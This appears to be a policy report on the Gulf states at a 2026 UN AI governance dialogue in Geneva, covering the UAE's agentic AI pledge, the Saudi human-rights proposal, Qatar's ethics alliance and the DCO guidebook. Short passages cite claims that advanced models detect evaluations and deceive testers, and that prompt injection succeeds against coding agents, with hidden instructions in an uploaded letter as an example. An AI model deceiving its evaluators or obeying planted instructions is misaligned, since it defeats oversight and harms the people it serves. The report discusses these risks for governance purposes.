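WAM appears to have worked at least partly from a text prepared in advance. Its report, dated 9 July, described the Scientific Panel's presentation as still to come, though the Panel had presented its findings on the morning of 6 July. The report also listed the organisers as the ITU, more than 50 UN partners and the Swiss government, which describes the AI for Good summit. Al Olama did not make the points WAM attributed to him in his plenary speech, but he may have made them in another session that week. A longer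 official version of the speech may also exist, since delegations could email written statements to the secretariat.

### Speaking for the president, and meeting Guterres

According to WAM, Al Olama took part on behalf of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and conveyed his greetings to the leaders present. Ministers commonly convey such greetings when they stand in for a head of state. In the same plenary, Tanzania's minister said she was speaking on behalf of her president, and Dlamini spoke for his king. In the transcript, though, Al Olama does not mention the president, and the co-chair introduced him by his own title.

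The minister was standing in for the president, which gave the visit a higher rank at home. This did not make the speech any more binding, because a minister who speaks in a governmental plenary already speaks for the state. The president's connection to the trip may help explain why WAM chose to report the 50% pledge, which the UAE government presents as the president's own directive.

On the sidelines, Al Olama met Guterres, who had appointed him to the High-level Advisory Body. WAM reported that Al Olama reaffirmed the UAE's support for the UN's efforts to build a global framework for cooperation on AI and stressed its use for sustainable development. WAM reported no remarks by Guterres, no agreement and no funding. The meeting would have been a natural occasion to announce a contribution to the Global Fund for AI, for which Guterres had promised proposals that same day.

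### Governing outcomes instead of models

The WAM version contains a policy proposal that is more practical than anything in the speech. Under it, governments would move from regulating technology to governing its "impact and outcomes", and would build "integrated ecosystems" of governments, important sectors and society instead of concentrating on individual AI models. The first change would alter regulators' daily work, but the second is too vague to test.

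Maria Ressa, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, told the Dialogue that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned gonorrhoea into diabetes. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 disability benefit claims a month, and 1,000 of them come with medical records in a language it reads badly. If it gets 3% of the ordinary claims wrong and 30% of those with badly read records, it makes 270 + 300 = 570 wrong decisions a month, an error rate of 5.7%.

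A rule on the model applies before the system goes live. It might require the developer to document the training data, to show that the system can give reasons for a refusal, and to get at least 95% of a set of past claims right. If only 1% of those claims have records in the difficult language, the measured error rate will be 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 3.3%, so the system will pass the test but fall short of the same standard in use.

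A rule on outcomes applies to what happens to claimants afterwards. It might require the benefits office to recheck a random sample of decisions every month, compare error rates between groups, count refusals overturned on appeal, and report how long people wait for their money. A comparison by language would probably reveal the 30% error rate within a month or two. Until then, about 300 people a month with badly read records would get the wrong decision.

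The rule on the model also misses harm from how the office uses the system. Even with the same model that passed the test, managers might tell it to refuse every doubtful claim to save money, or cut the staff who handle appeals.

The rule on outcomes misses problems that nobody measures. If it only capped the overall error rate at 10%, the system would comply. If it relied on appeals, and one in ten people with wrong decisions appealed, it would catch 30 of the 300 cases. People who gave up halfway through the form would not appear in the figures. The rule also would not reveal a security hole until somebody exploited it. Balaraman Ravindran, who presented the Panel's work on security, cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. A benefits agent that reads whatever claimants upload could be vulnerable to similar attacks, such as instructions hidden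 in a medical letter.

The Panel's presentations give some support to watching outcomes. One member, Menna El-Assady, said that models are memorising the answers to public tests, and that advanced systems can detect when they are being tested and deceive the tester. Tests before release are therefore less useful than they were. Another member, Joëlle Barral, called it paramount to measure the long-term impact of any AI system in use. But a third, Song Haitao, said that researchers can hardly measure the real effect of AI governance, whether for a business or for a country. A government that promised to govern by outcomes would therefore be relying on measurements that are still unreliable.

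A more serious objection applies to the most powerful models. Ressa described an AI model that had found a flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, in OpenBSD, a highly secure operating system. The same ability can help people fix such flaws or exploit them. If a model like that helps someone bring down a hospital network, regulating the outcome would come too late to prevent the harm.

Outcome rules are therefore a good addition to rules on models but a poor replacement for them, and WAM's word "shift" suggests replacement. In the panel discussion after the ministers spoke, Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, offered a way to combine the two. She proposed independent evaluation bodies, with tests adapted to each region and field, and no government contracts for companies that fail to meet the requirements. That would suit the UAE, which is about to buy a great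 deal of AI for its own ministries.

### The pledge on agentic AI

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the 50% pledge on 23 April 2026, less than eleven weeks before the Dialogue opened. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim was to convert half of the government's "sectors, services, and operations" to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the work, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs the taskforce.

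#### Half of what?

The announcement did not define what counts towards the 50%, and official descriptions have varied since. In July WAM described the target as half of government "operations". By August it covered "operations, services, and tasks", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. In November it covered sectors, services and processes.

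The choice matters a lot. A ministry might have ten services, one of which handles 90% of its transactions, with the rest split equally among the other nine. If it converts five of the small ones, it has converted half of its services but less than 6% of its transactions.

It is also unclear how much the agents will do alone. In April Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that can act "without human intervention". But the August workshop's slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", and WAM's Arabic report from Geneva translated agentic AI as "assistant" AI. That wording may just be a translator's choice, but a system that prepares a decision for an official to sign is much easier to introduce than one that makes the decision itself.

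Ministries and federal entities will largely measure their own progress. The cabinet told each one to form a team under its minister or head to set targets and choose indicators, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government will also assess ministers on how well and how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them good reason to count progress generously and little reason to report that an agent is making mistakes.

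#### Progress by November 2026

Work began quickly but was mostly preparation. On 12 May Al Gergawi briefed the prime minister, with Al Olama present, and his team was still "identifying the requirements and mechanisms" it needed, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. That month the cabinet also approved a list of first-phase services and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees. On 20 May Al Gergawi presented the framework to more than 400 senior officials, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026).

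The government unveiled its first four working agents in May, according to Middle East AI News, and in June it gave 50 federal entities 90 days to build their own. Early work focused on routine jobs such as tax auditing and procurement. In August officials extended the project to policymaking and strategic planning. In September a ministerial council chaired by Sheikh Mansour moved the project into what it called its implementation phase. The previous phase had mostly involved training staff and surveying the government's work to decide what to convert.

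On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy, along with FedAI, a shared platform through which federal bodies can get AI models and tools. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists the main targets:

- train 80,000 federal employees in AI
- cut the time needed to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least 50%
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%
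- run at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems on secure government infrastructure

Two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners for FedAI. The cabinet also approved Mira, an AI agent that will help the public use government services, but it is not due until 2027, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

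None of these announcements gives the share of government that the UAE has converted so far, seven months into the 24-month period. The targets also don't fit well with the call to govern by outcomes. Training and secure hosting are inputs. Speed is an outcome, and ministries can measure the improvement if they recorded how long things took before. The accuracy target is closest to what a claimant would care about, but "90% better" means little without a starting figure and a definition of an error.

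#### Was it a first?

WAM's English report called the UAE the first country to commit to agentic AI in 50% of government operations. That may well be true, since few governments would set such a target. In April Sheikh Mohammed made the stronger claim that his government would be the first to deploy agentic AI widely. Nobody can confirm that until the UAE has done it and published a count. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* made the claim conditional on meeting the deadline, and a later article in the magazine called the UAE only "among the first".

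Portugal is making a similar attempt. Shortly before Al Olama spoke, its minister for state reform, Gonçalo Matias, told the plenary about his government's plan for an "Agentic State". Portugal named no percentage for the plan, which covers licensing, procurement, healthcare and crisis response and includes digital replicas of the administration on which officials can try out policies.

### The Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem

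The other achievement in WAM's report is the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, which the UAE cabinet approved in April 2025 together with a new cabinet office to run it. The cabinet said the system would link federal and local laws to court rulings, procedures and public services. It would also track how laws affect the population and the economy and suggest amendments, but people would still decide what becomes law.

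The government expected the system to make drafting up to 70% faster. WAM wrote in July 2026 that it would also improve the quality of legislation, but did not report how many laws had been drafted with it, how much time it had saved or any measure of quality. Speed is an odd main goal for a legislature, because drafting is only part of making a law and some of the delay comes from consultation, where people find mistakes.

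Whether the UAE can claim a world first depends on how the claim is worded. AI had been used to draft laws before April 2025. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that a councillor had used ChatGPT to draft it. The UAE announced something far more ambitious, a permanent national system that connects drafting to evidence on how existing laws work, and may be the first government to have approved one. WAM's Arabic report claimed that this was the first AI-supported legislative system of any kind, which is harder to defend.

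The part of the system that tracks the effects of laws is the closest the UAE has come to the outcome-based governance that WAM attributed to the minister. If it works as described, the government could use it to check whether the agents in its ministries are treating people correctly. Outsiders could judge the findings only if the government published them.

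## What Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states said and launched

The ministers Abdullah Al-Swaha of Saudi Arabia, Mohammed Al Mannai of Qatar and Al Olama spoke close together on 6 July. Bahrain's minister followed the next afternoon. Oman sent an under-secretary, who did not speak in the plenary, and there is almost no record of Kuwait taking part.

### The Saudi delegation

Al-Swaha, the communications minister, led the delegation, which included SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi. Other members included Latifa al-Abdulkarim, who had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Dialogue, and representatives of the Saudi Human Rights Commission and a centre for cultural exchange, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The head of the kingdom's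 communications regulator, Haytham Alohali, also attended.

The delegation therefore brought together the two parts of the Saudi government that work on AI abroad, the communications ministry and SDAIA.

### Al-Swaha's speech

Al-Swaha began with a verse of the Koran about people depending on one another. He said that two countries hold 90% of the world's AI compute and intellectual property, and asked whether the UN accepted that future for its more than 190 members. His compute figure matches the Scientific Panel's combined share for the United States and China, though the Panel counted only the largest AI supercomputers.

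Part of Al-Swaha's answer was to build more data centres in Saudi Arabia. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the kingdom was investing to reach 6 gigawatts in the coming years and that the world would need more than 80. Six gigawatts is 7.5% of 80, and Saudi Arabia has about 0.4% of the world's people. In the same plenary, Kazakhstan's minister described a project of at least 1 gigawatt, and Uganda's minister said the next day that Africa holds less than 1% of the world's AI compute. More data centres in Saudi Arabia would help Uganda only if Ugandans could afford to use them, and Al-Swaha said nothing about prices or terms.

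The official account of the speech, the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps* (2026), omits both the 90% and the 6 gigawatts. In it, the minister says that Saudi Arabia links East with West and North with South through its location, digital infrastructure and leadership in energy. He also calls the kingdom the heart of the Arab and Islamic worlds and promises language models that serve a large part of the world's population. None of these statements is in the transcript. As with Al Olama's speech, the press office may have worked from a longer prepared text.

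Other countries also offered to connect the world. Kazakhstan promised a fibre-optic corridor between East and West, and Thailand offered itself as common ground between competing powers. Saudi Arabia's energy and capital set it apart more than its location does.

The ministry also says the kingdom's work, including its role in founding the DCO, has helped give more than a billion people access to advanced AI. The DCO's 16 members have about 800 million inhabitants in total, many of whom are not online, so the figure is at best a goal.

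### Access to AI as a human right

According to the ministry, Al-Swaha said the world should move from discussing internet access as a human right to recognising access to AI as one. In the transcript he makes the same comparison in weaker words, saying that "this room" declared the internet an "essential necessity" ten years ago and that governments then failed collectively. He adds that future generations will never forgive them if they now fail to declare AI an "existential necessity".

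The difference may come from translation, since he seems to have spoken at least partly in Arabic. The Arabic account in Okaz uses the ordinary term for a human right and describes AI's effect on humanity as *masiri*, or fateful, which an interpreter could easily translate as "existential". Whatever he said, Saudi Arabia wanted people to hear a call for a human right. The Arabic text refers to working to make access a right, which is more accurate than "recognizing" it, because no such right exists yet.

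#### What the UN has said about the internet

The UN has not declared internet access a human right either. Al-Swaha was probably thinking of a non-binding resolution that the Human Rights Council adopted in July 2016. The Council affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, condemned deliberate shutdowns that violate human rights law, and asked governments to take a rights-based approach to expanding access. It treated the internet as a means of exercising rights that people already had, above all freedom of expression.

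He was right that governments have failed to connect everyone. Costa Rica's minister told the plenary that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Most of them cannot use AI until they have electricity and an internet connection, so a right to AI would have to include much of the unfinished work of getting people online.

The closest equivalent in existing law is the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Saudi Arabia has long been a non-party to that treaty.

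#### What it would oblige governments and companies to do

If access to AI became a right on the usual model, a government could not cut people off without good reason. Blocking a chatbot because it criticises the ruling party would be a violation. The government would also have to stop companies from excluding people unfairly, for example by offering an AI tutor only to boys.

The expensive duty would be to help people who cannot pay. At $2 a month per person, a country of 20 million people would need $480 million a year, not counting the cost of phones or of connecting villages to the grid. Human rights law allows poor states to meet duties like this gradually, as their resources permit.

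Companies would owe much less under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which a panellist in Geneva recommended as part of the basis for AI governance. Under these principles, a company should avoid violating people's rights and help repair any harm it causes, but it does not have to give its product away. An AI developer could still charge for its best model or stay out of a country, unless national law required otherwise.

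The proposal is poorly suited to addressing Al-Swaha's complaint that two countries hold most of the compute, because a human right mainly binds each government towards the people on its own territory. A farmer in Malawi could demand access from her own government, but she would have no practical way to claim computing time from the United States, China or Saudi Arabia.

"Access" could also mean very different things, from a free chatbot to the strongest models or the compute to train one's own. Even basic use is uneven. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dialogue that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South.

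The right would need exceptions too. Anna Korhonen of the Scientific Panel said that much of today's AI is too risky for children. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led charity, said that many young people are increasingly sceptical of the technology. Some people will care more about being able to insist on a human doctor or official than about access to AI.

Still, even a non-binding text could help campaigners when a government shuts a service down, as the 2016 resolution did for the internet. It could also strengthen a ministry's case for spending money on local languages or rural connections. For that to work, someone would have to define the minimum and specify who pays for it, which Al-Swaha did not do.

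#### Whether anyone took it up

No other government repeated the proposal in either plenary, according to the transcript of the first day and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, which covers the second afternoon. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity building, said that all *countries* have an equal right to develop and use AI, and China said much the same. A government can use that right to object to another government's restrictions, such as those on chip exports, but its own citizens cannot claim anything under it.

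The proposal did not appear in the report from the human rights session either. Linda Bonyo, the Kenyan lawyer who presented the report, spoke about children, funding for rights groups, the treatment of AI workers and the visa refusals that had kept Africans away from Geneva. Delegations could also submit written statements, so support for the proposal may have gone unnoticed.

Most speakers who mentioned human rights wanted those rights to limit what people do with AI. Switzerland, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends rights online, warned about arbitrary surveillance. The Saudi proposal would not address that, because a government could give every citizen a chatbot and still use AI to watch them.

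### Whom the Saudis met

The two Saudi officials divided their meetings neatly: Al-Swaha met ministers, and Alghamdi mostly met the heads of international organisations or their deputies.

| Saudi official | Met | Relevance to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Swaha | Mohammed Al Mannai, Qatar's communications minister | Fellow DCO member |
| Al-Swaha | Shaza Khawaja, Pakistan's IT minister | Pakistan holds the DCO presidency in 2026 |
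| Al-Swaha | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister | Her country helped to design the Dialogue, and she co-chaired its session on safety |
| Al-Swaha | Jonathan Reid, Barbados's innovation minister | Small island state outside the DCO |
| Alghamdi | Khaled El-Enany, director-general of UNESCO | ICAIRE works under UNESCO's auspices |
| Alghamdi | Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization | Sets international labour standards |
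| Alghamdi | Sangbu Kim, World Bank vice president for digital and AI | Finances digital projects in poorer countries |
| Alghamdi | Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister | Germany takes part in the network of AI centres |

Al-Swaha's meetings covered AI, the digital economy, infrastructure, technical training and digital inclusion, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva to Strengthen Partnerships in AI* (2026). The ministry gave a single list of subjects for all four countries and reported no agreements. Alghamdi also attended the meetings.

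SDAIA's president and El-Enany discussed cooperation with UNESCO and partnerships to develop ethical policies for AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026). He talked with Houngbo, Kim and Wildberger about governance frameworks, responsible adoption and risks to society and labour markets. He invited them to an AI ethics forum that SDAIA was organising with UNESCO and ICAIRE in Riyadh that September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*.

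Saudi Arabia's choice of partners suggests that Al-Swaha was maintaining relations within the DCO and getting to know small states in Latin America and the Caribbean, where the organisation has no members. Alghamdi seems to have been courting institutions whose presence in Riyadh would make a Saudi event look international. Neither reported meeting the American, Chinese or Emirati delegation, though the published lists may be incomplete.

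On 7 July Senegal's minister, speaking for the network of AI capacity-building centres, said that Saudi Arabia and Kenya had initiated it. He listed Brazil, China, Germany, India and Japan among the participants. This is better evidence of Saudi influence than anything in the Saudi ministry's own reports, because it comes from another government and the network has attracted members well beyond the kingdom's usual partners.

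### Qatar's Global Alliance for AI Ethics

Al Mannai set out three objectives in the plenary. The first was to narrow the gaps in compute, data and skills, with open-source models available to all, including in Arabic. The second was to have safe AI systems and national rules that work together. The third was for governments to respect human rights and international law when they use AI.

He then said that Qatar would launch a global coalition on AI and invited other delegations to contribute. The coalition is called the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE). Qatar's state news agency, QNA, reported its launch on 7 July in *Qatar Announces Launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics*.

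The alliance is based at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, which belongs to the state-backed Qatar Foundation. It aims to bring more cultural traditions and ethical perspectives into technical standards and regulation, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN*. The Qatari newspaper Al Sharq wrote on 11 July that the university wants a "multipolar" global debate on AI ethics.

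There is a good practical case for this. The Scientific Panel found that current AI serves only a handful of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and at least 1,000 others already have the foundations needed. Ethics and law also differ between places. A Qatari who asks a chatbot how to divide an inheritance needs an answer that accounts for Islamic law, and a model trained mostly on American material may get it wrong.

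Governments could use cultural difference as an excuse for censorship. A ministry could demand that the same chatbot refuse questions about women's rights or criticism of the ruler. The Arab Group's statement in June left room for such demands by asking for regard for cultural particularities. Al Mannai's reference to international law suggests a limit on them, but the alliance will have to decide what to do when local values and international law conflict.

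#### Members and status

It is unclear who belongs to the alliance apart from its host. Al Mannai's invitation suggests that Qatar announced it first and planned to recruit members afterwards. A university can organise research and meetings but cannot commit governments to anything, so the alliance is much less formal than the DCO, which has a treaty and a Council of ministers.

The UN's involvement was also limited. Qatar Foundation's *Global Alliance for AI Ethics hosted by QF’s HBKU launches in Geneva* (2026) places the launch "on the margins" of the Dialogue and says that the UN's technology office supported the alliance's "flagship" roundtable. Supporting a roundtable is not the same as endorsing the alliance, but the connection was useful because that office will coordinate the secretariat for the next Dialogue in New York.

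It is also unclear whether the alliance has done much since July. On 5 December 2026 Qatar's minister of state for international cooperation, Maryam Al Misnad, launched an ethical charter with minimum standards for using AI in humanitarian work, the Doha newspaper Al Arab reported. The subject would suit the alliance, but nothing so far links it to the charter. Until the alliance names its members and publishes some work, it is best to treat it as a Qatari university programme with international ambitions.

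### Bahrain and the study of a treaty

Bahrain's minister of transportation and telecommunications, Sheikh Abdullah bin Ahmed Al Khalifa, spoke on 7 July. He said Bahrain was working on a national AI strategy, had adopted the Gulf Cooperation Council's AI ethics framework in 2025, and had moved about 85% of the government's computing workloads to the cloud.

He also gave the most careful description yet of Bahrain's plan for an AI treaty, saying that Bahrain, with the DCO, was leading "exploratory work for initiating a study" of a treaty initiative. He said the aim was cooperation on AI risks and compatible approaches to safety, with respect for each country's policy priorities. Exploratory work is a much earlier stage than the negotiations that the DCO's secretary-general had described as under way in February.

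Bahrain might find more support for a treaty outside the Gulf than within it. None of the other three Gulf ministers mentioned a treaty. Austria's state secretary told the Dialogue that the world needs a binding framework, and Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, wanted binding rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. Algeria asked for a just and responsible global agreement.

The next speaker, the American representative, said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. That position is an obstacle to a treaty. Without the United States, a treaty could still bind the countries that buy and use AI, but it would have little direct power over most of the companies that build the strongest models.

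### Oman and Kuwait

Ali bin Amer al Shaithani, an under-secretary at the ministry of transport, communications and information technology, led Oman's delegation, which included the country's ambassador in Geneva and specialists from two ministries. He said that Oman had the capabilities to contribute to global work on responsible AI and was ready to cooperate with the UN, according to the Oman Observer's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future* (2026), but he asked for nothing specific.

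These remarks do not appear in the transcript of either governmental plenary. The co-chairs ran out of time on 7 July and apologised to delegations that had not spoken. Oman may well have been among them, because ministers generally spoke before lower-ranking officials. Oman's Foreign Ministry said the country was contributing to discussions and workshops, so its officials may have spoken in a smaller session.

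No Kuwaiti spoke in the plenaries either, and it is unclear whom Kuwait sent, if anyone. This is a little surprising, because Kuwait had held the DCO's presidency in 2025 and had hosted the assembly that endorsed the Guidebook five months earlier. Kuwait was part of the Group of 77, so Uruguay's statement covered it too.

### The six states compared

| State | Most senior representative | Main demand | Launched in Geneva |
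|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Communications minister | Access to AI as a human right; less concentration of compute | The Guidebook, through SDAIA and ICAIRE's session with the DCO |
| UAE | Minister of state for AI | Safeguards against "tyrannical" AI | Nothing reported |
| Qatar | Communications minister | Open models, safe systems, respect for human rights | Global Alliance for AI Ethics |
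| Bahrain | Transport and telecommunications minister | Cooperation on AI risks, perhaps through a treaty | Nothing new; described its treaty study |
| Oman | Under-secretary | Safe and reliable AI, in general terms | Nothing reported |
| Kuwait | Unclear | None of its own | Nothing reported |

The four ministers who spoke agreed that AI should benefit more countries and that governments should cooperate on it. None of them responded to Guterres's call for environmental transparency, although the UAE had raised the subject in June. They also did not mention the Global Fund for AI, which Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported from the floor. Three minutes was enough time to make a pledge, and the richer Gulf states could afford one.

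Saudi Arabia and the UAE competed most directly, since both presented themselves as suppliers of AI infrastructure to countries that lack it. In their speeches, Al-Swaha stressed Saudi Arabia's domestic capacity, while Al Olama stressed Emirati investment in Africa and South America. An African government choosing between them would have to weigh the price of renting compute in Saudi Arabia against the terms of hosting an Emirati data centre.

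Saudi Arabia and Qatar competed on AI ethics. Saudi Arabia already had ICAIRE and UNESCO's backing when Qatar announced an alliance on much the same subject. The two could work together, and their ministers met that week, but for now both are offering to convene foreign universities and ministries interested in AI ethics. No minister spoke for the Gulf Cooperation Council, and only Bahrain's minister mentioned it.

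## The session of the DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE, and the guidebook it launched

The DCO launched its Ethical AI Guidebook for Policymakers in Geneva at a session called "Responsible, Trusted, and Safe AI for Prosperity: From Principles to Practice". It convened the session with two Saudi bodies, SDAIA and the AI ethics centre ICAIRE.

The DCO (2026) wrote in its press release that policymakers, companies, academics, civil society groups and international organisations took part, but it named no speakers. It quoted only its secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, who commented on the launch. It did not report that any government had promised to use the Guidebook.

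### Whether the session belonged to the Dialogue

Cyprus Mail's *DCO launches AI guidebook to help governments develop regulation* (2026) dates the launch to 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. The article closely follows the DCO's press release, which is dated 8 July but does not give the day of the session, so the newspaper may have mistaken the release date for the launch date. Arab News' *DCO launches ethical AI guidebook* (2026) places the launch "during" the Dialogue. The DCO used "at" in its headline and "on the sidelines" in its text.

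It is also unclear whether the session was one of the UN's 59 official side events. It does not appear in the programme that the Internet Society published, which lists only the side events held online. Others took place in person, such as one that the ethics network Globethics advertised in *Policy dialogue panel* (2026) for noon on 7 July in Room G at Palexpo. The DCO could have had a similar slot on either day and issued its press release afterwards, or it could have held its own event on 8 July, when many of the same people were still in the building for the AI for Good summit.

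The uncertainty makes little difference to the Guidebook's standing, because even official side events had no defined role in the co-chairs' summary, and the DCO does not claim that the UN endorsed the Guidebook.

On the afternoon of 8 July, SDAIA also took part in a Saudi presentation at Palexpo about the kingdom's AI industry and research. ITU's *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists it as a separate session, which was part of the World Summit on the Information Society forum.

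### AlYahya in the main programme

AlYahya was more clearly part of the Dialogue than her organisation's session was. On the afternoon of 6 July she sat on the second panel of the thematic session on AI's opportunities and implications. The other panellists included Kenya's technology envoy, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, a deputy head of UNICEF and a member of the Scientific Panel. The moderator, Caitlin Kraft of the advocacy group Women at the Table, promised "no more principles", because the panel was about the mechanisms for governing AI.

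Kraft asked AlYahya what makes cooperation on AI work between countries with unequal capacity. She asked for one example that had worked and one that other countries should avoid. AlYahya gave neither, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *AI opportunities and implications*. She argued that each country should find its competitive advantage, and asked whether every country needs to invest in a 100-megawatt data centre. She said some countries have compute and others have "the brainpower". With a framework for sharing intellectual property, she said, they could work together while the second group builds its own infrastructure.

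This division of labour would suit Saudi Arabia, which plans to build 6 gigawatts of data centres. Whether it would suit the countries that supply the talent depends on the framework. If Pakistani engineers train a model on Saudi chips, somebody has to decide who owns the model and what happens to it if the chips' owner raises the price. AlYahya did not go into this, but she said at the end of the panel that countries "can't continue becoming consumers and users" and should create their own models. She also asked for better data, and for infrastructure that can survive natural disasters, political tension and economic crises.

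### Do countries lack principles or capacity?

The DCO linked the Guidebook to a broader argument. "The world does not lack principles", AlYahya said in the press release, because everyone agrees that AI must be responsible, trustworthy and inclusive. She thinks it lacks the capacity to act on them. She did not say this on the panel, although some accounts of the launch present the statement alongside the panel.

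Many people in Geneva agreed with her. Rashid Khan, a technology entrepreneur who co-chaired the thematic session, said the gap was in "practical mechanisms". A co-founder of AI Safety Asia, which trains officials in Southeast Asia, said civil servants there need practice making decisions, such as how to buy and evaluate an AI system and what to do when it behaves unexpectedly. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported a general call to move from abstract ethics to implementation.

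An Omani official, standing in for his under-secretary at the same thematic session, was more optimistic about capacity. He said that every country could build AI tools for its own culture and language, and that Oman had done so. But he was talking about making products, and a country with good programmers may still have nobody who can inspect a hospital's AI system.

AlYahya's argument is probably right about a small health ministry with two lawyers and no data scientists. It is much less convincing about governments in general, because their agreement on principles is shallow. Two governments can both support privacy while one bans live facial recognition at protests and the other installs it to keep public order. Training their officials would not settle that disagreement, and might make the second government better at surveillance. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can afford as many experts as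 they need, so if they do not publish the error rates of their ministries' AI systems, lack of capacity is not the reason.

In the same comment, AlYahya made a second complaint, this one about power, saying that "more than half the world's nations are not holding the pen" while others design the AI age. A manual can help a ministry write better domestic rules, but it gives the ministry no say over American export controls on chips or how a company in California trains its models.

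The DCO also drew on outside work for its own tools. It used principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the G20, and then consulted people in its member states. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI* (2024) records that it developed its governance framework and assessment tool with Access Partnership. In the captions of that event, IGF's *Building Ethical AI* (2024), the firm's representative describes it as a global consultancy on technology policy and regulation. Using existing principles and hiring experts is sensible for a small organisation, but it means that much of the drafting still happened outside the countries AlYahya was speaking for.

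### What the Guidebook contains

The Guidebook is dated June 2026. In a two-paragraph summary, the DCO (2026) calls it a "practical implementation manual" for its member states, although AlYahya offered it to "every government" and anyone can download it. It is intended for policymakers, regulators, national AI task forces and digital economy planners. The summary names the manual's parts but defines few of the terms.

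#### The governance spectrum and a country's maturity

The Guidebook gives guidance on an "AI governance spectrum". Such a spectrum generally runs from self-regulation by companies, through non-binding guidance, to laws with penalties. The World Bank's *Global Trends in AI Governance* divides the options into industry self-governance, soft law, hard law and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision.

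A government can move along the spectrum over time. The DCO secretariat found in its *AI Global Practices Report* (2025) that countries with prescriptive laws had built them on the principles of softer approaches.

In the Guidebook, where a country should start depends on its maturity. The summary does not list the maturity levels or explain how to measure them. The DCO has a separate tool for assessing readiness, the AI-REAL Toolkit, which it presented in October 2025. It describes the toolkit and the Guidebook as complementary.

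The reasoning behind such advice is that a law needs people to enforce it. If a country has no data protection authority and few technical staff, an ambitious AI act may go unenforced, and a government that starts with training and purchasing rules may protect more people. But foreign companies can sell the same product in countries with weak institutions as in countries with strong ones, and people where institutions are weak will have less protection from it. If governments treat low maturity as a reason to wait, those people could go without legal protection for a long time.

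#### Soft, medium and hard levers

The Guidebook sorts policy measures into soft, medium and hard levers and gives examples from healthcare, public services and education. The DCO does not define the three grades in its summary, but the usual distinction would be the consequence of ignoring a measure. On that basis, a training guide would be soft, because a hospital can ignore it without penalty. A condition in a public contract would be medium, because a supplier that ignores it can lose the contract. A law would be hard, because a company that breaks it can face a fine or a ban.

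The middle grade is the most useful part of this scheme for a poor country, because a government that cannot police a whole industry can still refuse to buy a product.

#### From principles to risks

All 16 DCO members adopted seven principles for ethical AI in February 2025, and the Guidebook maps them to categories of risk. The DCO had already published such a map for its AI Ethics Evaluator in *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025). The Guidebook probably follows that map, since the DCO presents the Guidebook and the Evaluator as parts of one toolkit.

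| Principle | What it requires | Risk category in the Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Somebody is responsible for the system at every stage | Accountability failures and oversight gaps |
| Human autonomy and oversight | People can review decisions and intervene | Accountability failures and oversight gaps |
| Transparency and explainability | People know that AI is in use and why it reached a result | Transparency deficits and inadequate explanations |
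| Fairness and non-discrimination | No unjust effects on protected groups | Discrimination and unfairness |
| Privacy | Consent, data protection and cybersecurity | Privacy and data protection threats |
| Sustainability and environmental impact | Efficient use of energy, and use of AI for climate action | Environmental impact and resource consumption |
| Human-centred development and social benefit | The system serves human well-being | Harm to human welfare and society |

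There are six categories for seven principles because the DCO merged accountability with human oversight, which it found hard to measure separately. This is reasonable for a questionnaire, but an organization can have one without the other. For example, a benefits office may know which manager is responsible for an AI system whose decisions nobody can overrule.

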